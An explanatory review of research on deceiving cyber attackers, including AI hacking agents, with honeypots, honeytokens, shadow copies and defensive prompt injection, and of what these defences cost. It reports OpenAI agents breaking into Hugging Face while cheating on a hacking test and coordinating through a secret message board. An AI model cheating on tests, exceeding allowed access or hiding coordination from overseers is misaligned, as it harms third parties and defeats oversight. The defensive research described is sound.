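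Another ReSCIND team, Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues, tested 33 skilled hackers, using each as their own control and paying them $150 an hour. They reported the study in *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers* in January 2026. Base rate neglect means ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case. For example, suppose 1 per cent of women screened have breast cancer, and a test detects 80 per cent of cancers but wrongly flags 9.6 per cent of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has only about an 8 per cent chance of having cancer, but many people guess a much higher figure because they focus on the test result.

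The hackers could attack two servers that looked recently updated. One ran vulnerable software of about the age expected on such a server, while the other ran software so old or unusual that it should have made them suspicious. Each hacker had two one-hour sessions. In one session, the suspicious server held only irrelevant files, and in the other it also held about 20 files that resembled the data they were trying to steal.

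The added files raised the hackers' median number of interactions with the suspicious server from 40 to 104 (p = .032), which would give a defender more chances to notice the intrusion. Hackers also took more of the irrelevant files. They took more lookalike files too, but this means little because the control session had none.

The evidence for delay and prevention is weaker. The median time spent exploiting the suspicious server rose from 8.86 to 13.59, but the difference could easily be chance (p = .14). The hackers stole about as many real target files as before (p = .55). Charles River Analytics, the company that led the team, claims its system "could successfully thwart cyberattackers", but in this experiment it distracted them without preventing the theft.

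It is also unclear whether base rate neglect contributed to this. The hackers answered a standard questionnaire on the bias, and their scores predicted neither their behaviour on the suspicious server nor how much the lure affected them. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire, with only four questions, was too crude to detect differences among people who mostly answered correctly. In a later survey, most respondents knew that the odd software was rare on up-to-date Windows servers. Trying an easy way in may have been a sensible use of a few minutes, especially in an exercise with no penalty for being caught.

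Other ReSCIND experiments have studied different biases. SRI, a research institute, ran hacking contests called SaikoCTF at conferences, online and in a laboratory. *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (2025) used such contests to study people's tendency to draw firm conclusions from small samples. An attacker who checks two or three machines and finds them all alike might assume that the rest of the network is the same. Bhat and colleagues report that manipulating this tendency changed how attackers behaved.

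The two larger ReSCIND experiments compare a network containing lures with one that has fewer or none. Any attractive decoy might have produced similar results, whether or not it exploited a particular bias. To isolate the bias, researchers would need to give the control group decoys that are just as visible and plausible but do not trigger that bias.

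## Does deception work against AI agents that attack on their own?

The professional red teamers hindered by decoys were people, who tire, get frustrated and blame their tools. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line. It reads what a tool returns, decides what to do next, and repeats this until it finishes the task or uses up its budget. Attackers already use such agents. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ARTEX, an open-source framework that coordinates several agents, came out in July 2026 and that criminals and spies were using it by late August.

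An agent might be easier to deceive than a person, because it knows a network only through the text the network returns, and the defender can write some of that text. But an agent does not tire after an afternoon spent on worthless records, and its operator can run many copies at once and retry at little cost. Deterrence also seems unlikely if the agent never checks whether the attack is still worthwhile. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI reported afterwards that its models rarely gave up on any task in the test, although 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

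### Seeing a trap and attacking it anyway

Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai gave 21 language models the same *Honeyquest* questionnaire that people had answered. *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026) reports the results, which the company summarises in *Hacking the Hackers* (2026). The models made 10,962 decisions on 174 questions, or three per model for each question. Their answers were compared with those of the 47 people in the original study, 12 of them competitive hackers and 35 security professionals.

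The models fell for traps 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the people. Rates for individual models ranged from 61 to 92 per cent.

The models had often noticed the trap. When a model expressed suspicion in its written reasoning, it still attacked 73.4 per cent of the time and avoided the trap 20 per cent of the time. Prinos and colleagues call this the recognition–action gap. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98 per cent of cases and fell for one in 73 per cent, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one in 10 per cent and fell for one in 68 per cent. Across the 21 models, those that noticed more traps were not clearly better at avoiding them (a rank correlation of 0.08), although a sample this small could have missed a moderate relationship.

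The gap may be due more to the questionnaire than to the models' judgement. The questionnaire had no penalty for marking a line for attack, and the models marked most of what looked promising. They also identified 77.6 per cent of the genuine weaknesses, against 44 per cent for the people. A low threshold for attacking would explain both results, and it is a reasonable policy for an attacker who does not mind being noticed.

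Part of the gap may also come from questions that contain several suspicious lines. In one published example, Kimi K2.5 correctly flagged two lines as decoys and then chose to attack a third, which was also fake. In an answer like that, the model fails to recognise one of the decoys, which is different from attacking one it has already recognised.

Horizon3.ai concludes that more capable models are no better at resisting traps, but its figures are mixed. The rate fell from 92 to 77 to 73 per cent across Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and from 82 to 72 per cent between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In the Kimi family it rose from 61 per cent for K2 Thinking to 92 per cent for K2.5.

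Decoys had made people less likely to find the genuine weaknesses, but they had no significant effect on whether the models found them. An agent that can follow every lead doesn't have to choose between a decoy and a real weakness. Horizon3.ai therefore recommends using decoys as alarms and not relying on them to draw an agent away. That advice follows from the results, but only live attacks can show whether a decoy can keep an agent occupied.

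### Decoys beside a real target that stays open

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes 15 techniques for hiding assets from agents, luring agents into giving themselves away, and trapping them in pointless loops. Most of the techniques do not rely on prompt injection, the planting of instructions for the model in the text it reads. The paper reports encouraging results from an early set of live tests, in which the techniques protected 11 practice machines with a 100 per cent success rate.

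Similar traps did nothing to stop newer models in one test. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents attack 15 web applications from CVE-Bench, a collection of real, publicly documented flaws that researchers can reproduce in a laboratory. Four models each had three attempts at every application, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt. In one condition, the researchers planted 13 fixed traps drawn from earlier work, including *Cloak, Honey, Trap*. They also tested their own system, AgentSnare, and two honeypots: Cowrie, which has a scripted command line, and HoneyLLMd, whose replies come from a language model. The table shows how many applications each model broke into at least once.

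| Attacking model | No defence | 13 fixed traps | Cowrie | HoneyLLMd | AgentSnare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Total out of 60 | 29 | 29 | 19 | 13 | 0 |

The tasks differed from those in the 2025 tests, so better models may not be the only reason the fixed traps failed. The agents' records suggest that the agents ignored six of the traps because these were unrelated to what they were trying at the time. They gave up on another five after one or two checks, and on the last two because they had already found a working attack on the real application.

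AgentSnare addresses those failures with a fake computer that grows as the agent explores it. When the agent asks for a file that does not exist yet, a small language model writes one that fits the attack so far. The system records everything it has shown so that later answers agree with earlier ones. Agents sent 49.9 per cent of their tool calls to the decoy. Of their 724 claims to have finished the task, 648 were based on evidence they had found there.

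The real flaw stayed open, so AgentSnare protected the applications only as long as the agents kept choosing the decoy. If half of an agent's calls go to the decoy, raising the call limit from 200 to about 400 would let it make as many calls elsewhere as it could without the decoy. Every run had the same limit, so the zero in the table could mean that AgentSnare delayed the agents for a long time but would not have stopped them permanently.

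It is also hard to say which part of AgentSnare produced the zero result. In a separate test against a different attacking model, a language model with no special training and no record of past answers left 4 of 15 applications exploitable, compared with none for the full system. Its share of the agent's calls was only 5.8 percentage points lower than the full system's. With 15 applications, a difference of four could be due to chance.

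Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) also left the real flaw open in *AgentTrap*, but their decoy had a much smaller effect. It was a fake page beside the vulnerable one, and its replies became more tempting as the agent showed more interest. They tested eight publicly available hacking agents, each with two language models and three attempts per model. Attacks on the real page succeeded in 46 of 48 runs (95.8 per cent) without a defence and 38 of 48 (79.2 per cent) with AgentTrap.

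Most of that reduction came from two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, whose successes fell from 11 of 12 to 5 of 12. The other six agents' successes fell from 35 of 36 to 33 of 36. AgentTrap also tries to make an agent hand over the secret key it uses to reach its language model. This worked in nine runs, all with the same two agents. Several agents running on Claude models recognised the request as an attempt to steal the key and refused.

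All 48 runs used a single flaw that the agents nearly always found. An agent that quickly finds a way in has little reason to look at anything else. In Ghifiardi's *Optional Traps* (2026), a model with 9.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, attacked a mock records service that leaked a genuine key on one of its pages. In each of the two sessions with decoys, the model read the key, used it and exported the records in six requests without visiting a decoy. Ghifiardi concludes that a trap has to sit on the attacker's path, because an agent can skip anything off that path.

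### Moving a working exploit to a copy

Agents in the AgentSnare test abandoned several traps after one or two checks. Even a single check can be enough to protect the real target if the defender acts on it. Roh and colleagues built a defence that makes the real target unreachable after the attacker reveals itself once.

Before any attack, a language model reads the application's source code and lists up to ten places an attacker might target. A second model uses that list to plan fake pages, hints that lead to them, and honeytokens. Neither model is given the application's actual flaw. A router, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, then monitors each visitor. It treats a visitor as a suspect after attack-like requests or a burst of requests for missing pages. It confirms the visitor as an attacker if they use a honeytoken, touch a decoy, or attack a listed location.

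From then on, the router sends every new request from that visitor to a shadow copy, a separate running clone of the application that contains a fake secret. The attacker carries on with what looks like the same system. In Zhu's terms, AgentSnare relies on incentives, and the router adds a guard.

Roh and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, Claude Opus 4.8 attacked 40 applications from CVE-Bench. In the second, ARTEX attacked the same 40, and in the third it attacked 20 new applications that had not been used to design the defence. The agents had to find the flaw themselves and were instructed to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts, whether or not the defence was in place. CVE-Bench's grading software checked the real application in every run and, in the ARTEX experiments, the shadow copy as well.

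| Experiment | Real target compromised without the defence | Real target compromised with the defence | Exploit worked on the shadow copy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 applications | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, same 40 applications | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new applications | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The zero in the second row comes from 31 valid runs. One application never started, another failed during set-up, and Roh and colleagues disqualified seven runs in which ARTEX used a forbidden web tool. ARTEX didn't compromise the real target in those seven runs either. Across both experiments, ARTEX had valid runs against 30 defended applications that it had broken into without the defence. It compromised none of them, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11.6 per cent.

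The last column shows that the defence redirected working exploits to the shadow copy rather than stopping them. Of the 15 new applications that ARTEX compromised without the defence, it exploited the shadow copy of 12. If the lures had merely confused ARTEX, its exploits would have failed on the shadow copies too. An attacker who reached the real application before the router acted would therefore probably have succeeded.

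On the original 40 applications, the router took a median of six requests and 27 seconds to confirm ARTEX as an attacker, and the shadow copy then handled about 95 per cent of the requests in a typical run. But in 2 of the 31 runs, attack attempts reached the real application first, though none succeeded. In another run, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to an address that did not exist before it opened a decoy and the router confirmed it as an attacker. The planning model also missed the vulnerable part of the application in 17 of 39 plans. In those cases, protection depended on ARTEX finding a lure, or attacking somewhere else on the list, before it found the flaw.

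The result for Claude Opus 4.8 is weaker evidence because Roh and colleagues developed the defence using that model and those applications. An extended version of the defence had stricter rules for confirming attackers and used a language model to add decoys during the attack. It cut Claude Opus 4.8's successes from five to one, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .22). The simpler version had left no room for improvement against ARTEX.

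ARTEX also passed false findings on to its operator. In 30 of 110 valid runs with either version of the defence, it reported a planted secret as a genuine discovery, and in 20 of those it had no working exploit. Five of its reports called one item a decoy and presented another planted item as real. In one of these, ARTEX tried a leaked administrator password, found it did not work and labelled it a decoy, but reported a fake key from the same file as real. This resembles the gap in the questionnaire, although the reports do not show the order in which ARTEX found the items. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

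The study counted only one run per condition for each application, so it cannot show how much the results would vary. The bigger doubt about real use is whether the router can link requests from the same attacker. In the experiments every attacker had its own entry point, but on the internet an attacker that changed its address would look like a new visitor and get another chance at the real application.

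### How much of the protection comes from deception?

In the two ARTEX experiments with the simpler version, the router confirmed only 23 of 51 attackers because they touched a fake page or another decoy. It confirmed the other 28 because they attacked a real part of the application that the planning model had marked as risky. An ordinary intrusion detection system could have used that signal without decoys.

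A defender could also respond to the same signals by blocking the attacker. Roh and colleagues did not test this, and they say their results do not show that moving an attacker to a shadow copy is better. Blocking would have protected the real target from the same requests, but it would also have revealed that the attack had been detected. An agent that can easily retry might then come back from another address. The shadow copy's main advantage may be that an agent whose attack appears to be working has no reason to do so.

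Ghifiardi made the missing comparison for a simpler kind of defence. A model with 4 billion parameters attacked the records service 60 times, 20 in each of three conditions. In the baseline condition, a page leaked a real key, and the model stole the records every time. In the hardened condition, the page no longer existed, and the model never stole the records. In the third condition, the page contained a honeytoken instead of the real key. The model again stole nothing, but it tried the honeytoken in 19 of 20 sessions, and the service detected the model and cut it off.

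Hardening therefore prevented the thefts, while deception added detection. The experiment's design made this outcome likely, because the service had one planted weakness and Ghifiardi told the model where to find the leak and the records. Once the leak was closed, the model had no other way in, so there were no thefts left for deception to prevent. Twenty sessions without a theft are also compatible with a true success rate of up to 16 per cent in either condition.

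The applications that Roh and colleagues protected still had flaws that the defender did not know about. Defenders cannot patch flaws they have not found, so decoys and routing can help there in a way that hardening cannot. When the defender does know about a flaw, Ghifiardi's result is a good reason to fix it first.

An alarm can still prevent a theft if it triggers a response in time. Ghifiardi tested this separately with a scripted attacker that held a valid key, so hardening alone would not have kept it out. When the attacker logged in to a honeypot, the alarm cancelled its access, and the service refused its next attempt to export records within about 0.3 seconds. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

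### When a legitimate agent takes the bait

A honeytoken's alarm is reliable only if legitimate users leave the token alone, and a company's own AI agents may not. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, several attacking agents shared the records service with one legitimate agent. The legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it visited the page with the planted key, used that key instead of its own, and lost its access.

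That happened once, with a 4-billion-parameter model, so it is weak evidence of how often a larger one would do the same. But it does show that an agent can set off an alarm without bad intent, just by trying a key that looks useful. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as strong but not conclusive evidence, and keeping the response limited and easy to reverse. The test service, for example, cut a client off for only 15 minutes.

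Sending a legitimate user to the shadow copy by mistake would be more serious. Roh and colleagues' router never moves a visitor back, so the user would keep using a fake application and might enter real orders into it. In 117 runs, the router never sent a simple program that followed links around each application to the shadow copy. But the program did not log in, search or upload anything, and a company would need to test those activities before trusting the router with its customers.

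### Will better agents see through the decoys?

The work on *Rouxii* (2026) has shown that agents can be made much better at recognising decoys. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested AgentSnare against such an agent, running on GPT-5.4. It still sent 39.6 per cent of its calls to the decoy and broke into none of the 15 applications. It was more careful about its claims, 77.6 per cent of which rested on decoy evidence, compared with 96.5 per cent for an ordinary GPT-5.4 agent. Even without a defence, the agent broke into only three applications, so the test had little room to show AgentSnare failing.

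Several early honeypots for AI attackers relied on prompt injection, but *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train and build agents to resist it. Other traps contain text that triggers a model's own safety rules, so that it refuses to continue. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes a test of such traps by Tracebit, which sells honeytokens. Claude Opus 4.8 gained full administrator access in 93 per cent of runs without the trap and in none with it. But Schneier points out in *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) that such traps work only on agents that have safety rules, and he expects more attackers to run models without these rules on their own computers.

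Tracebit's later study, *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), covers 773 attacks by seven models on a test network in Amazon's cloud, each lasting up to two hours. The network had ordinary honeytokens from the start, but nobody was responding to the alarms, and agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs. After Tracebit added nine more traps, they did so in 13 of 70.

The extra traps also slowed the agents down. Within five minutes, agents reached an objective in 41 of the 71 runs without the extra traps and in none of the 70 runs with them. When one type of trap was used alone, GLM 5.3 still reached an objective in all ten runs, but took 31 minutes on average instead of 4.

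Another type of trap, a fake security report that described real targets as decoys, worked by discouraging the agents. With this trap alone, four of the models reached an objective in 2 of 40 runs instead of 39, and some stopped early without touching targets they could have exploited. The human red team in the Tularosa pilot also dismissed real machines as fakes. This is an unusual way to protect real targets, because an agent that doubted the report would have a list of what to attack.

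The protection varied greatly between models. With all nine traps in place, four of the seven models never reached an objective, but OpenAI's Astra reached one in 8 of 10 runs. Tracebit says that more capable models are harder to deceive. This claim is easier to believe than its headline figures because it goes against the company's commercial interest. Tracebit also expects its traps to end up in the training data of future models.

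### OpenAI's advice after its own agents' attack

Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton of OpenAI discussed the break-in at Hugging Face at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) quotes their advice to invest in slowing down attacking agents with honeytokens and other deception. An agent that finds a password would have to consider whether using it might raise an alarm, and "uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker."

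Cox writes for Tracebit. CounterCraft's *Deception Made OpenAI’s List of Countermeasures. Here’s Why* (2026) gives a matching account of the talk, but both companies sell deception. SC Media's trade report *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) does not mention deception. There is little reason to doubt the quotation, but deception was one of several recommendations, and the vendors naturally gave it more attention.

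OpenAI's own technical report puts less emphasis on deception. It lists "deception-based tripwires" among the measures the company is adding to detect suspicious activity in its research systems. Its lessons for other organisations stress basic protections, such as limiting access and isolating systems, with several independent layers of defence. They do not include the advice to slow attackers down with deception.

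The incident shows how deception could help detect attacking agents. The agents began using a company software store as a secret message board on 12 May, but OpenAI's staff opened a security incident only on 5 July, after the store had stopped working. Over the following days, the agents collected and tried out many passwords and access keys. A few fakes among them could have alerted staff sooner. The training organisation SANS also recommends deploying deception widely, arguing that agents cannot easily tell valid credentials from decoys.

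It is much less clear whether uncertainty would have slowed these agents. The argument depends on an agent trying to avoid being caught. In the questionnaire, models that suspected a trap usually attacked it anyway, and an agent that does this sets off the alarm without losing any time. Tracebit's traps did cause long delays, but mostly by giving agents false leads to follow and work to do, rather than by making them hesitate over a password.

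The agents in the incident also shared what they found, so CounterCraft argues that a fake credential picked up by one agent would mislead the whole group. Sharing could equally help the attackers, since one agent that recognised a decoy could warn the others, and the group would lose only one attempt. Ghifiardi's small test with several attackers did not settle this. The service cut off three of five agents within a minute of offering them the bait, and the other two kept their access, but all five were requesting the records from an address that did not exist.

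## Does deception cost the attacker more than it costs the defender?

Several of the defences against AI agents run language models of their own, so the defender pays for every reply too. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues argue that defenders should judge a decoy by what it costs each side, rather than by how realistic it is or how many intruders it detects. Their measure is the deception exchange rate, or DER:

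DER = Σ wᵢBᵢ / C

Here Bᵢ is the effort that attacker i wastes in the decoy, and wᵢ is how much that attacker matters to the defender. C is what the defender spends on shared equipment, storage that keeps a separate fake environment for each attacker, AI and staff time, plus the risks of running a decoy.

### An exchange rate with no break-even point

An attacker's effort has four parts: time spent in the decoy, number of commands, number of visits, and the complexity of any files they upload. Minutes and commands can't be added together, so the evaluator divides each figure by a maximum, such as the longest visit in the experiment, and takes a weighted average of the results. This average, B, lies between 0 and 1. The evaluator scales the defender's costs in the same way.

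Cantelli-Forti and colleagues work through one session on their own honeypot. The attacker typed about 18 commands, compared with about 40 in the busiest session, stayed about a third as long as the longest visitor, and came twice. Weighting these three measures equally gives a B of about 0.29. Dividing that by the defender's scaled costs, which total about 0.6, gives a DER of about 0.5.

This doesn't mean that the defender spent twice as much as the attacker. If the busiest session had contained 80 commands instead of 40, B would have been about 0.23 and the DER about 0.4, although neither side's real costs would have changed. A DER of 1 isn't a break-even point either, because B is an average while C is a sum of several terms.

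The rate can therefore only rank designs, and only if the evaluator uses the same maximums and weights for all of them. Even then, the ranking can depend on the weights. Giving time the most weight favours a decoy that holds a few intruders for hours, while giving commands the most weight favours one that draws thousands of them. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues advise against claiming a favourable exchange unless it holds under cautious assumptions.

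The attacker's costs are also harder to measure. A defender can log their own storage, electricity and staff time, but may not know whether an hour of activity in a decoy took an hour of a skilled person's work or came from an unattended script. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues measured only the defender's costs.

### Making a convincing decoy cheaper to run

The honeypot imitates a Linux machine that people log in to remotely. At first, each session used about 13,100 tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. Letting the scripted honeypot Cowrie handle the commands it supported cut this to about 7,300. Shorter prompts, a store of earlier answers and other changes reduced it to about 4,900, 63 per cent less than at first.

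The model ran on the researchers' own workstation, where a session used an estimated 0.3 watt-hours of electricity. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs less than a hundredth of a cent. The workstation and the staff who maintain it would cost far more.

One model, Gemma 4 26B, passed 97 per cent of automatic plausibility checks when the researchers sent it commands directly, but only about 57 per cent inside the honeypot. This was partly a side effect of the savings, because Cowrie handled the easy commands and left the model with the unusual ones. The model also printed its reasoning on the screen, which no real Linux machine would do. Suppressing the reasoning and fixing some of the answers raised the pass rate to about 100 per cent on a short test of 13 commands. The researchers did not test whether a suspicious attacker would be fooled.

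Another way to save money, described in *HydraPoT* (2026), is to send simple commands to cheap models and keep powerful ones for complex requests. In its tests, this lowered the running cost while keeping the answers nearly as faithful as those of a honeypot that uses only a powerful cloud model. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues suggest in their review, *SoK* (2025), that a fixed honeypot, filled in advance with model-written content so that it needs no model during an attack, may be more cost-effective against scripted bots.

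### Both sides' bills in Honeyval

In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) measured what attackers and defenders each spent on AI. Their honeypots imitated 16 web applications, and five inexpensive language models wrote the replies. The attackers were Claude Code, Gemini CLI and a simple agent the researchers built and ran on two models. Each agent had a goal, such as deleting a database table, that it could not achieve on a honeypot. The researchers told the agents to give up if the goal seemed out of reach and to leave if they detected a honeypot.

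The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests per run to the language-model honeypots and 30.7 to simple rule-based ones. They identified 24 per cent of the language-model honeypots and a much larger share of the rule-based ones. Some of these detections were little better than guesses. In one test, Gemini CLI flagged 33 per cent of honeypots but also 26 per cent of real applications.

Vero and colleagues define "cost advantage" as the attacker's AI bill divided by the honeypot's. It averages 3.5 but varies widely. The table shows the results for four of the honeypot models against the researchers' own agent. A figure below 1 means the defender paid more.

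| Model running the honeypot | Agent on Gemini 3 Flash | Agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.55 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 1.2 | 3.2 |

Switching the same agent to a more expensive model multiplied the defender's advantage by about 3 to 7. The defender cannot rely on this advantage, because the attacker chooses the model and pays nothing when using a stolen account.

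Averaging ratios also biases the result in the defender's favor. If one pairing has a ratio of 4 and another has a ratio of 1/4, the average is about 2.1, even though the two results favor each side equally.

The ratio can improve without the attacker losing more. When Vero and colleagues told the honeypots to try prompt injection on suspected AI agents, the average cost advantage rose from 3.5 to 4.6, but runs became shorter and agents detected twice as many honeypots. In one pairing, with Gemini 3 Flash on both sides, the agent left after an average of 1.7 requests instead of 56.9, and the ratio rose from 0.55 to 1.5 because the honeypot had almost nothing to answer. A defender who wanted to waste the attacker's resources or learn about their methods would have been worse off.

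Vero and colleagues think that their figures understate what honeypots could achieve. Their honeypot processed the whole conversation again before each reply, while an agent could send many requests with one short script. Reusing earlier replies reduces this processing, but when they tried it with Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini CLI detected 59 per cent of the honeypots, up from 38 per cent. Agents often cited inconsistent replies as evidence of a honeypot, and sometimes cited slow ones. The honeypot models took 3 to 14 seconds to answer a typical request.

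The sums were small, often less than $1 per run. The deception did not cause all of the attacker's spending, because an agent would also have spent something attacking a real, well-protected application before giving up.

Real attackers usually have other targets to move on to. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, studied agents with a limited budget to spend on a mixture of real machines and honeypots. When an agent suspected a honeypot, it had to decide whether to continue or move on. With a detector to guide these decisions, agents could spend their budgets effectively and compromise real machines. Attackers who leave as soon as they suspect a honeypot limit how much of their budget any single honeypot can use up.

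### Tracebit's cost per objective

Tracebit measured how much attacking agents spent on AI for each objective they completed. The average was $1.33 on a cloud network with ordinary honeytokens and $31.10, or 23 times as much, after the company added its nine traps. These figures cover six of the seven models because the cost records for the seventh were incomplete.

Most of the increase came from agents achieving less. Spending per run rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9, depending on the model, while the average number of objectives completed per run fell from 2.48 to 0.23 across all seven models. Models that completed no objectives with the traps in place still added to the total cost.

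The estimate is more cautious for OpenAI's Astra, which resisted the traps best. Its average cost per run rose from $5.55 to $21.77, while its completed objectives fell from 2.4 to 1.1. The cost per objective therefore rose from about $2.31 to $19.79, a factor of 8.6. But that is only about $17 more per objective, which would not deter an attacker who expects to steal data worth thousands of dollars.

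The delay may help the defender more than the attacker's added expense does. Astra's runs lasted 81 minutes on average with the traps and 9 minutes without them, although these figures include any time an agent kept working after reaching an objective. An extra hour is worth little unless a security team responds to the alarm in time to remove the intruder. Tracebit acknowledges that some attackers have plenty of time and money and can run many attempts at once. It considers keeping them from their objectives more important than raising their costs.

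Tracebit's traps don't use a language model during an attack, so the defender pays nothing extra when an agent spends hours on them. But the company doesn't say how much the traps cost to design, install and maintain. It says it has invested significantly in its test network and expects to have to keep revising the traps as models improve. Its customers would pay for that work through their subscriptions.

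### One attack at stated token prices

Roh and colleagues published enough data on their shadow-copy defence to compare what each side spent on AI. Planning the decoys cost a median of $2.02 to $2.40 per application, depending on the experiment, and took 7 to 16 minutes. An optional language model that added decoys during an attack cost $1.76 to $1.92 per attacked run. The attacker, ARTEX, used a median of 9 to 14 million input tokens and 0.19 to 0.28 million output tokens per run. Most of the input was text the model had already processed, for which providers usually charge much less.

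For a worked comparison, take a run with 12 million input tokens, 90 per cent of them at the reduced rate, and 0.24 million output tokens. Assume two sets of prices per million tokens. A cheap model costs $0.20 for new input, $0.02 for repeated input and $0.40 for output. An expensive one costs $5, $0.50 and $25. The attacker's bill is then

- cheap model: 1.2 × $0.20 + 10.8 × $0.02 + 0.24 × $0.40 ≈ $0.55
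- expensive model: 1.2 × $5 + 10.8 × $0.50 + 0.24 × $25 = $17.40

Suppose the defender pays $2.20 for a plan, which it can reuse, and $1.80 per attack for the optional model.

| | Attacker uses the cheap model | Attacker uses the expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's bill per attack | $0.55 | $17.40 |
| Defender's bill for the first attack, plan only | $2.20 | $2.20 |
| Defender's bill for the first attack, with the optional model | $4.00 | $4.00 |
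| Defender's bill for each later attack, plan only | $0 | $0 |
| Defender's bill for each later attack, with the optional model | $1.80 | $1.80 |

If the attacker uses the expensive model, the defender spends less than the attacker from the first attack. If the attacker uses the cheap one, a defender who uses only the plan breaks even after four attacks, but one who also uses the optional model spends $1.25 more than the attacker on every attack. ARTEX ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the cheap prices are probably closer to what its users pay. The optional model did not clearly improve protection against ARTEX, so a defender could leave it out.

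This comparison still attributes the attacker's whole bill to the defence, although ARTEX also used tokens when it attacked undefended applications. Roh and colleagues do not give separate token figures for defended and undefended runs. If the defence accounted for the entire gap between 9 and 14 million input tokens, and output rose in proportion, it would have added about $0.23 to the attacker's bill at the lower prices or $7.25 at the higher ones. At $0.23 per attack, it would take ten attacks to add as much to the attacker's bill as the plan cost the defender. Even these estimates may overstate the defence's effect, because ARTEX had 25 per cent more time in the defended runs.

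The token bill also excludes the cost of hosting the shadow copy. For a company with 500 applications, the plans would cost about $1,100 in total. If hosting each copy cost $50 a month, the copies would cost $300,000 a year, even if nobody attacked. A company would probably reserve this defence for its most exposed applications.

### The people who answer the alarms

Staff time can easily cost more than the tokens. If a security analyst costs $60 an hour, a 20-minute investigation costs $20, which is more than the attacker's whole bill in either column of the table. That money is well spent if the alarm is real, but when the deception raises a false alarm, only the defender pays.

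According to *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), fake storage folders, accounts and passwords in the cloud cost almost nothing to run, but earlier research has neglected the work between an alert and its investigation. The paper proposes giving that work to AI agents. This could save money, but it creates a new risk because an attacker can plant text in a decoy for the investigating agent to read.

Cantelli-Forti and colleagues use the term "absorption" for turning warnings into action, such as isolating a machine or fixing a flaw. They expect AI to make warnings plentiful while the capacity to act on them stays scarce. If so, another decoy is worth little to a team that already can't keep up with its alarms. An adviser quoted in ITPro's *How to use cyber deception in your security strategy* recommends sending each alert where responders will see it and including which honeytoken was used, where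 it was and who used it.

### The UK trials

Laboratory tests cannot show what it costs to keep decoys working for years on a live network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has been running trials to learn more about this, and published early lessons in December 2025. ITPro reports that 121 organisations and 14 vendors of deception products took part. The work included 10 product trials, and the settings ranged from cloud services to industrial equipment.

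Most of the organisations thought deception could be valuable, especially for detecting new kinds of attack and learning about attackers. But the NCSC found a lack of measures based on outcomes. The thefts that deception prevents are much harder to count than decoys and alerts. The NCSC also warned that organisations without a clear strategy risk installing tools that produce noise instead of useful information.

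Badly configured decoys can be worse than none, because they may miss an intruder while giving the organisation a false sense of security, and may even give attackers a way in. The NCSC says decoys need continuing work as the network changes. For example, when a company renames its servers or moves to a new login system, decoys that still follow the old pattern will stand out.

About 90 per cent of the organisations preferred not to advertise that they used deception, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. The NCSC thinks they may be missing an opportunity, because some research suggests that attackers become less confident when they believe deception is in use. But the evidence that a warning alone hinders attackers is weak, as the Tularosa results showed.

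The NCSC also says that deception can waste attackers' time. But neither ITPro nor Infosecurity Magazine reports how much time or money attackers lost in the trials, or any comparison with similar organisations that did not use deception. The trials provide useful evidence about what makes deception hard to run, but not yet about how well it works.

The NCSC plans to collect evidence on a much larger scale, with targets of at least 5,000 honeypots on the UK internet, 20,000 inside organisations' networks, 200,000 in cloud services and two million honeytokens. Even rare false alarms would add up at that scale. If one honeytoken in 1,000 caused a false alarm each year, and each alarm took half an hour to investigate, staff across all the organisations would spend 1,000 hours a year on them. If one in 50 did, the total would be 20,000 hours, or roughly a dozen full-time jobs.

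### Why is there so little evidence from live networks?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published field study comparing breaches or losses at similar organisations with and without deception. Kahlhofer and Krieger (2026), in *Beyond Guesswork*, say even basic methods for measuring how well deception works remain underdeveloped.

Honeypots on the open internet collect plenty of data, but Bridges and colleagues found in *SoK* that most of the activity these honeypots record seems too simple to show how language-model honeypots would fare against sophisticated attackers.

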